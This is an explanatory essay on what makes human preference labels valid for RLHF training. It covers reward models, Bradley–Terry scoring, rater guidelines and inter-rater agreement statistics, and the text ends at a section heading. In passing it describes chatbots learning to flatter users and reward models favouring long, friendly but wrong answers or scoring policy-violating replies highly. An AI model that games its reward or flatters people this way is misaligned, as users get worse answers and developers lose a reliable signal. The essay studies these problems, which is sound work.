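# What makes a human preference label valid for training AI systems

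## Preference labels, the models trained on them, and what validity means

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses a person, called a rater, preferred. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels because nobody has written a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The usual way to train on the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict raters' choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

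Whether this makes the chatbot better depends on what the labels measure. A developer can't tell from a label alone whether the rater was careful or rushed, knew the subject or guessed, or answered a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

### One label, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether eggs can go into the freezer in their shells. Response A is long and friendly, and says that they can and will keep for months if wrapped well. Response B says in two sentences that they can't, because the egg expands and cracks the shell, and that the user should beat the eggs first and freeze them in a tub. B is right, but a rater halfway through a shift reads both quickly and picks A.

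Training on that choice follows a procedure that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these so that it would follow instructions. The contractors then compared responses from the models, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limited how much this training could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

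The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The rater's choice about eggs therefore affects the chatbot only through the reward model, which generalises from it to questions that no rater saw. If raters often choose as this one did, the reward model may learn to give long, friendly answers higher scores, even on questions about tax and medicine.

The InstructGPT raters also had to infer what other people wanted, because most prompts came from users of OpenAI's interface. They skipped a prompt when the task was very unclear. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a rater could read a prompt differently from how its author intended it.

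Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, needs the same labels but trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as a one-stage alternative.

### What the rater can record

The interface determines how much of a rater's view the data records. Lambert describes the common formats in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF.

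| Format | What the rater enters | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | The basic comparison task |
| Tie allowed | A, B or about the same | Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots |
| Graded strength | How much better one response is | An eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work |
| Thumbs up or down | Good or bad, for one response | Demonstration site of the Allen Institute for AI |
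| Separate ratings | A score, say 1 to 5, for each response alone | Often kept as extra information |

These choices matter most when the two responses are close. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can be with a pair of responses ChatGPT once showed him that were nearly identical in content. A tie button would have let him report that he saw no difference. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one response, and the label records a preference the rater didn't have.

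Graded scales record how strongly an annotator prefers one response. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores in HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, run from –3, where the first response is much better, to 3, where the second is much better. Reward model training usually treats slight and strong preferences the same, though, because nearly everyone first reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected", as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides.

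A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, or train directly on thumbs up and down with an algorithm designed for unpaired labels. A rater can also rank several responses at once. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from each prompt were so strongly correlated that treating them as separate data points made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the researchers processed them together. Because of this correlation, 36 comparisons by one rater on one prompt provide much less information than 36 from different raters and prompts.

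### From choices to scores

Most reward models get from choices to scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, $r$, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of choosing either one. With a difference of 1, raters choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with a difference of 2 and 95% with a difference of 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages, so OpenAI had to choose a zero point. It used the average score of the answers its raters had written.

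Training works by surprise. For each label, the formula gives a probability that the rater would choose as they did, and the training procedure shifts the scores to raise that probability. Say the reward model currently puts A one point above B. Another label for A is no great surprise and widens the gap with a force of 0.27. A label for B is more of one, and narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. The two forces cancel out when 73 labels in every 100 favour A. With enough labels on one pair, then, the difference in scores is simply the split between the raters, written in another unit. (In practice a pair may get only one label, and the reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs.)

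Very different groups of raters can produce the same split. In one group of 100, 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. In another, all 100 waver, and each picks A about 73% of the time. In a third, 46 prefer A and the other 54 have no view and pick at random, which on average adds 27 to A's total. The score difference is 1 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether the raters who picked B held a different opinion or were guessing.

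Some developers have moved away from Bradley–Terry. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of two responses and scores each for helpfulness. The report cites research in which such models generalise better than traditional reward models. But NVIDIA trained its model by rewarding predictions that matched the preference rankings and helpfulness scores in its data, which the report calls the "ground truth". A better architecture will therefore learn any errors in those rankings more faithfully.

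### Where human labels stand in 2026

Developers now train models on two other kinds of feedback besides human labels. One is automatic checks, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, NVIDIA describes compiling a model's C++ solutions to olympiad problems and running them against tests. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. The other is AI feedback, where a language model grades responses, often against a written list of criteria. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on checkable or criteria-graded rewards "now a standard stage of post-training", the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

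Human preferences are now used mostly for what no program can check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists checkable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning and puts RLHF near the end, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. For the later 3.5 model, NVIDIA ran both kinds of training together. It also built an "alignment teacher", trained mainly by RLHF on a mix that included newly collected preference data. It then trained the final model to imitate this teacher alongside specialist teachers for reasoning, vision and other skills. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation and 30% in the second, which concentrated on chat quality and vision.

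A single reward can also combine all three sources. To train its model to follow instructions, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) combined rule-based checks, AI judges and a trained reward model for general quality. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that violated the company's safety policy still got 3 or more from the reward model. The general quality score was therefore not a valid measure of compliance with the policy, and more training on it would not have fixed this. Microsoft AI now gives any response that violates the policy the minimum reward, whatever its other scores.

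New labels are expensive, and developers often reuse the same few public collections. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, a portion of Arena's votes and some synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture. The first Nemotron-Cascade used 82,000 pairs, of which about 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Its developers generated additional pairs by having a stronger model write bad responses and a weaker one write good ones, so that they knew the "right" choice in advance. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used no new labels. Its RLHF stage used an existing open reward model and only the prompts from a well-known preference dataset. So "RLHF" in a 2026 report may refer to training for which nobody compared any of that model's responses. This reuse also means that a flaw in HelpSteer3 affects several models.

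Outsiders can rarely look for such flaws, because developers publish so little about how they collect labels. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Closed developers disclose less. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that crowd workers still do "preference selection". The paragraph that mentions this covers pay and working conditions, but not how many workers there are, who they are or what instructions they follow. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the types of text in the training corpus. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 refers to information from "our users or human trainers and researchers". Google's (2026) summary of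 Gemini's training data names "human-preference data" as one ingredient, in wording that also appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Stanford CRFM, which grades companies on openness, marked Google's methods of acquiring data, a category that includes human annotation, as "Not disclosed" in its *Google Transparency Report*.

Commercial practice explains part of the silence. Lambert says that a typical small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, that much of the early data is thrown away, and that the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the results. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private too. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later took them down, and Lambert recovered a copy. Without seeing the instructions, an outsider who finds that a chatbot flatters its users cannot tell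 whether the raters followed them.

### Three assumptions

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues identify three assumptions behind using a label as a training signal: the rater has a preference between the responses, the task captures that preference, and combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal.

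Researchers have mostly argued about how to combine different people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Averaging the two produces a preference that neither user holds. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other assumptions deserve attention first, because debating how to combine preferences is pointless if some of the labels never recorded preferences. For example, a rater who has to score a routine greeting may have no preference but must still enter a score.

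Researchers disagree about how often the assumptions fail. The classic justification for representing someone's preferences by a single number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Among other conditions, it requires that a person can compare any two options, and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options are complicated. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, regardless of how they actually choose between those two.

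Ghafouri and colleagues treat the assumptions as true to varying degrees. They expect the assumptions to hold well enough when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions. This position seems more useful than a general complaint, because a developer can test it on a particular set of labels. But a developer learns little from a label that any rater would have given, and more from labels on close calls and questions about values, where the assumptions are weakest.

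### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the same rater or another one repeats it. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its user wants it to measure.

A test can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a teacher sets a maths test made up of long word problems, and some of the pupils are still learning the language. She gives a similar test a week later and the pupils come out in nearly the same order, so the test is reliable. But several pupils near the bottom can do the arithmetic and couldn't read the questions. The test is therefore a poor measure of maths, and giving it a third time would not correct the order.

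The equivalent among raters is a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", a case Ghafouri and colleagues use to show the limits of checking for consistency. This rater will give the same answers next month and will agree with anyone who reads the word the same way. But if the developer wanted to know which reply would comfort a distressed user, the labels instead record which reply the rater found more informative.

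A single label cannot be valid if it is unreliable. If the rater could just as easily have chosen the other response, the choice is uninformative. Many unreliable labels can still be informative together if their errors are random and average out. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

### What a label could be valid for

A label is valid or invalid for a particular purpose, and developers rarely state theirs. The label from the rater who picked the wrong answer about eggs could have at least three purposes.

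A developer might use the label to predict what the same rater will choose next time. If this rater reliably prefers long, friendly answers, the label is valid for that purpose even when the chosen answer contains a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model fits this purpose most directly, and developers test for it when they check a reward model against labels they held back from training. A reward model could pass that test perfectly and still give a high score to an answer that wrongly recommends freezing eggs in their shells.

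Or the developer might want to know what the rater would choose on reflection, with the relevant information, enough time and full attention. This rater would presumably switch to B if told that the shells will crack. The label would then accurately record the choice the rater made, but not the one they would make on reflection.

The third possibility is that the label should show which response is in fact better. Here that is also B, but the response a rater prefers after reflection is not always the better one. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could study two proofs carefully and still sincerely prefer the flawed one. "Better" is also relative to the responses shown. Lambert points out that every response in a comparison can be wrong, and the rater will still have chosen one.

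The third purpose may not make sense for some prompts. Lambert opens his lecture with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. A reader might change their mind after a second reading, or after noticing that one of the poems hardly scans. It is hard to say what could make a label on those poems right or wrong, other than readers' considered judgement.

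## What a rater is asked to report: own taste, quality for the user, or fit with written rules

Raters can interpret the question "Which response is better?" in at least three ways. They can report which response they like more, which one would help the person who wrote the prompt more, or which one better fits the developer's written guidelines. The label alone doesn't show which of these a rater reported.

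Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter that has gone to 30 companies without getting an interview, and asks to be told in under 100 words what is wrong with it. Response A, at 130 words, says curtly that the letter never mentions what the applicant can do and that the second paragraph still names another company. Response B, at 80 words, sympathises, praises the applicant's enthusiasm and suggests a bit more polish. The rater hates curtness and likes B better, but thinks A would do more to get the user an interview. Under the project's guidelines, raters should prefer a response that keeps to a limit the user set, which favours B.

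When a rater compares two responses, at least two of the three questions must have the same answer. If response B is both warm and within the length limit, and the rater chooses it, the developer can't tell whether the rater liked the warmth or applied the rule about length. A reward model trained on the label may learn to reward either one. To find out which reason led to the choice, the developer would have to ask the questions separately or collect labels on pairs where only the warm response exceeds the limit.

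### Choice, preference and interest

Economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about what a preference is. In "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938), Paul Samuelson set out to build a theory of demand from what people buy, without any claims about what they think or feel. On this approach, a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, which suits a developer who only wants to predict the next click. But Samuelson's shoppers pay for the goods and take them home, whereas a rater is paid the same whichever response they choose and never has to use it.

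Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), defines a preference as an all-things-considered comparison, which includes everything the person thinks relevant, such as taste and duty. He rejects the idea that preferences are choices. On his account, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The rater who picked the wrong answer about freezing eggs may have wanted a correct answer above all and mistakenly believed that this one was correct.

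Amartya Sen had earlier argued, in "Rational Fools" (1977), that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something they expect to leave them worse off because they think it is right. A single ranking therefore can't describe a person's choices, welfare and principles all at once. A rater who dislikes curt answers but still picks A, because the job is to put the user first, is doing something similar on a small scale. Hausman would count that sense of duty as part of the rater's preference, while Sen would keep it separate from the rater's taste. Sen's approach seems more useful for preference labels, since the developer has to decide whether to train on taste or duty.

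"How Are Preferences Revealed?" (2008), by John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, distinguishes revealed preferences, which would explain what someone does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when people choose passively, when the options are complicated or unfamiliar, when someone is marketing to them, or when a choice's good and bad effects arrive at different times. Much of this applies to rating. The rater may never have faced the user's problem, and a friendly answer pleases immediately while the harm from bad advice comes later. Rating is also harder than shopping in one way, because the interests at stake are usually someone else's.

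*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel on the differences between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and interests. OpenAI's researchers chose the user's intention, as inferred by raters, "for simplicity".

### What "helpful" measures

Even a rater who tries to judge for the user must decide what counts as helpful. Psychologists call a quality like this, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to test measures of constructs. For example, psychologists have no agreed measure of anxiety to check a new questionnaire against, so they predict what else should be true of anxious people and see whether the scores fit. A failed prediction may mean that the questionnaire is bad or that the theory of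 anxiety is wrong.

For preference labels, the predictions might be that users who receive the preferred response finish their task more often and come back with the same question less often. Agreement among raters can't replace evidence that these predictions hold.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe three raters, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, one who takes it to mean supportive and one who takes it to mean actionable. The first would choose A for the cover letter and the second would choose B. The third might be unhappy with both, because neither offers a better opening paragraph. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the questions won't reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

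Psychometricians have tests that can help show whether groups of raters mean different things by "helpful". One is differential item functioning, which they use to find unfair exam questions. They compare pupils from two groups who have the same overall score, and check whether one group still does worse on a particular question. For example, the test would flag a wordy maths problem if pupils still learning the language got it wrong more often than other pupils with the same score. A developer could similarly compare two groups of raters who agree on most pairs of responses, and look for the kinds of pairs on which they disagree. If they disagreed only on prompts from distressed users, that would suggest that the groups mean different things by "helpful". Psychometricians also use cross-group factor analysis to check whether the same ratings rise and fall together in each group. Helpfulness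 ratings might rise with ratings for detail in one group and with ratings for warmth in another.

These tests need information about the raters and several items aimed at the same quality. They also can't detect a misreading that everyone shares. And a split between groups could come from different values. A rater may know that the developer meant "informative" and still think that kindness matters more. To help tell misreadings from differences in values, the developer can interview raters about what they took the word to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate if raters differ in their values, while if raters read the question differently, the developer needs a better question.

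*What Users Cannot See* (2026), an experiment on emotional support, illustrates how much an overall rating can leave out. Lay raters and experts looked for specific behaviours in responses generated under different personas. By majority vote, the lay raters found only 60% of the instances of a behaviour called "Endorse" that both experts had identified, and correctly judged it absent in 86% of the cases without it. They could tell which persona had produced a response more often than chance, yet they rated the personas about equally helpful and desirable. Those ratings may fairly record how the responses felt to read, but they would be a poor way to find responses that morally endorse something they shouldn't.

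### Two sets of instructions

Developers try to settle such questions with written instructions. OpenAI's excerpt from its InstructGPT instructions covers the final evaluations and is now mostly of historical interest. More recently, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published the guidelines for an NVIDIA dataset that more than 6,400 raters worked on and several current models reuse.

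| | InstructGPT, final evaluation | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | Truth and harmlessness, for most tasks | Overall helpfulness, then correctness |
| Responses that seem equal | Mark a tie | Slightly prefer the shorter one |
| Medical or legal advice | Rate it, with no exception in favour of helpfulness | Skip it |
| Borderline cases or matters of taste | Pick the one you would rather receive from an assistant | Call one "slightly better" |

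The InstructGPT instructions mix all three targets. Raters had to infer what the user meant, apply OpenAI's priorities, and fall back on what they would like to receive themselves. While collecting training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truth and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". OpenAI therefore evaluated the result by a different standard from the one it had used to train the reward model.

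OpenAI at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Raters instead checked for narrower things, such as violent content or advice that could cause harm. OpenAI also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

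NVIDIA's guidelines are much more detailed. Raters score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before comparing the two. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names the right winner but gives the wrong date and city ranks above one that gets only the winner wrong, because the user asked about the winner.

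Under the tie rule, a rater who sees no difference between two responses marks the shorter one "slightly better." The same label can also mean that the rater saw a small difference in quality or had a personal preference. NVIDIA averages the three most similar ratings for each pair, so if all three raters see a tie and follow the rule, the dataset will show a unanimous preference for the shorter response, even though none of them preferred it.

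Wang and colleagues found other signs that instructions shape what raters attend to. Raters mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their written justifications for code, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to an instruction to check whether code had enough comments. Raters may also receive guidance that isn't in the published document. Those managed by Scale AI tended to call one response clearly better, while those managed by another vendor, Translated, hedged more. Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though the two vendors also worked on different prompts.

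### What the rater thinks the model can do

NVIDIA's raters also had to skip tasks that the models couldn't do, such as summarising a web page from its address. Without that rule, the labels for these tasks would depend on what each rater believed the models could do. A rater who knew that a chatbot couldn't open links would prefer "I can't access that page" to a confident, invented summary, but one who thought it could would see that reply as a needless refusal.

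Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' beliefs about what a system can do affect their preferences. Their main example is a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that sometimes slips. A rater who overestimates the car's ability will therefore prefer the cliff road and teach the car to take a route it can't drive safely.

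Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but change the hidden score to the sum of the advantages of the actions in a stretch of behaviour. An action's advantage is how much better the agent does by taking it than by acting as the rater expects, assuming that it acts as expected afterwards. The model multiplies the difference between two scores by a number, $\alpha$, which sets how closely raters' choices follow the scores. An earlier model assumed that raters expect perfect behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues instead use whatever behaviour the rater actually expects, and argue that raters should ideally have in mind the best behaviour that training can achieve.

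They also prove a limit on the loss in a simple case where choices are error-free and the agent learns each situation separately. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

In one simulation, an agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs in it from a simulated rater's labels. When the agent had full control of its moves and the rater knew this, it scored 7.92 on average. When the rater wrongly expected it to move at random 30% of the time, it scored 1.71. An agent that moved at random half the time scored –7.36 with a rater who knew this and –8.45 with one who assumed full control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored higher with the rater who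 assumed full control (3.11) than with the accurate one (1.47).

The researchers then tested whether people's beliefs could shift their labels. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

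It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. A driving clip stops partway through a journey, so the viewer has to imagine the rest, but a rater can usually read a chatbot's whole answer. The effect seems more likely with agents that carry out long tasks, where a rater may see only some of the steps. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and showing them samples of the current model's behaviour. The samples need to be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by choosing flattering ones.

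### The case for detailed guidelines, and the case against

Detailed guidelines can make raters agree more. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.20 in the group that reported whether they personally found a post hateful and 0.78 in the group that applied detailed guidelines. The third group, which got a short definition of hate speech, scored 0.15 and disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. The researchers infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. If so, a developer who gives raters a one-line definition of "helpful" may still be collecting their personal opinions.

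Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset creators choose openly between a descriptive dataset, which records what different people believe, and a prescriptive one, which applies a single view set out in written guidelines. Disagreement between raters is a useful sign in a prescriptive dataset that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, but in a descriptive dataset it may be what the researcher wanted to find. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and dispute the view behind the labels, unless a company keeps them private.

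The objection is that people can apply the same rules consistently, as a kappa of 0.78 shows, even if the rules are wrong. The label then measures how well a response fits what the rule writers wanted. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines can leave out minority views if the people who hold those views have no part in the writing.

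Whether raters should follow detailed written rules depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. Detailed rules fit the first role well. They are a problem for the second if they dictate the answer the rater was supposed to find, and they defeat the purpose of the third.

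Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role that suits it. For the cover letter, a program can count the words, a recruiter can judge which response would improve the applicant's chances, and job seekers can say which tone they prefer. This seems better than using one kind of guideline for everything. NVIDIA does this in part by collecting separate ratings, but its raters still have to combine them into a single preference.

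Splitting the task would also make labels easier to correct. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters in the usual approaches don't record which guideline they used for each item. A developer who later drops a rule about length limits therefore can't tell which labels to collect again. Making raters name the rule adds work, and some will pick the label first and then look for a rule to fit it.

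## Agreement between raters and consistency within one rater

Raters agreed far more often when they were given the detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested. Researchers usually cite agreement between raters as evidence that their labels are reliable, but it doesn't show whether one rater would give the same answer twice. Researchers seldom measure this consistency, although disagreement between raters is hard to interpret without it.

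### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If they compare 100 pairs of responses and choose the same response in 63 of them, raw agreement is 63%. Two raters choosing by coin toss would agree on about 50 pairs, so 63% is only about 13 percentage points above chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

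$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If both raters choose the first response half the time, then by chance they would both choose the first in 25% of pairs and both choose the second in another 25%, so $P_e$ is 0.5. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 – 0.5) / (1 – 0.5) = 0.26, which means that agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

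Chance agreement rises when one label dominates. If both raters choose the first response 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance, and the same 63% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.12. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two raters checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5% and kappa was 0. The raters may have been right nearly every time, but one rejection is too few to show whether they could tell a good pair from a bad one. Developers can mostly avoid this problem with preference labels by shuffling the responses so that raters choose the first one about half the time.

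Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so on a five-point scale a four-step disagreement is penalised 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. On NVIDIA's preference scale from –3 to 3, weighted kappa therefore penalises two raters who choose "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" no more than two who choose "A slightly better" and "A much better". But once training reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected", the first two raters disagree completely and the second two agree.

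Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$. It works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing data, so it suits projects where each rater sees only some of the pairs. When two raters label every item with unordered categories, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa. James calls the two equivalent, but they differ slightly because alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies.

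For numerical scores, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. If those differences contribute two units of variance, and raters' habits and mistakes contribute one, the ICC is 0.67. Researchers can calculate the ICC for a single rater's score or for the average of several raters' scores, and the two values can differ widely for the same data. If single scores have an ICC of 0.4, the average of five has an ICC of about 0.77.

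The same caution applies to other statistics about averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used human comparisons to find out where people prefer adverts to appear in chatbot responses. It repeatedly split the preference labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. Another batch of preference labels from similar raters would therefore give nearly the same overall preferences, but individual labels might still differ.

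### Published figures

Figures from before 2025 are historical, because raters were judging much weaker models. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. Two raters agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, raters agreed with researchers about as often (77%, ±2 points) as researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points). Both figures exclude cases where either person was indifferent. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest.

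OpenAI reported similar figures for InstructGPT in 2022. The raters who produced its training labels agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Raters in a separate group, whose labels OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed with each other about 77% of the time.

Anthropic's figure from the same year was lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but they suspected that the sample was unusually bad, because their reward model also did worse on it.

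The ten-point difference could come from how the two companies managed their raters or from the task. OpenAI trained its summary raters on shared examples, gave them regular feedback and fired the lowest performers. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and picked its regular workers by how well they wrote to the chatbot. Anthropic's raters were also judging open-ended conversations, where there are more ways to disagree than over a summary of one or two sentences.

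More recent projects show how much a developer can raise these figures. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on prompts with images, better instructions raised the share of comparisons on which raters didn't disagree from 63% to 75%. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which uses long research reports, agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after the raters discussed the cases. OpenAI's researchers had likewise reached about 95% on the summaries they discussed. The 63% figure appears in three of these projects by coincidence, as each measured something different.

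After a discussion, though, the labels are no longer independent. We can't tell from the 85% figure whether one rater pointed out a factual error that the other had missed or just argued more forcefully.

### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA's agreement figures look far better than any of these, mainly because NVIDIA calculated them after filtering out much of the disagreement. Three to five raters judged each pair in its 2024 dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. They then kept the three labels closest to each other for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters gave –3, –1, 2 and 3, they would discard the –3, then drop the pair because the other labels spanned four points. This step removed 10% of the pairs and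 raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they dropped pairs whose remaining labels averaged zero after rounding, which made up 22% of the samples, and kappa rose to 0.878.

Discarding the labels that differ most from the rest can raise measured agreement without any rater changing their mind. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will always make the same choice. A developer who keeps only the three closest labels for each pair will find unanimous agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information.

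NVIDIA's raters agreed well above chance, with a raw kappa of 0.489. The filter probably removed some careless labels. But it raised kappa by discarding disagreement, so the rise can't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. Wang and colleagues take the filtered kappa of 0.878 as a sign of good reliability. A better test would be to give the surviving pairs to new raters and keep every label. If the new raters agreed nearly as well, the filter would have kept pairs that people do judge alike.

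The 2025 dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has an overall weighted kappa of 0.890, ranging from 0.857 for its multilingual part to 0.897 for code. These kappas were also calculated after the labels had been filtered. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but the published kappas don't separate the three effects. The 0.890 isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72%, which is a different statistic calculated on data at a different stage of cleaning.

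Filtering may still be worthwhile if it produces better reward models, but the evidence is mixed. NVIDIA excluded near-ties because it expected them to add noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that their filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out, and removing the raters with poorer agreement didn't help. One possible reason for the difference is that Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, so discarding a label meant losing the comparison, while NVIDIA could discard two of five labels and still train on the pair.

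This kind of filter also treats all disagreement alike. A pair could fail because the raters were careless or because they firmly held different views.

### Two crowds with the same agreement rate

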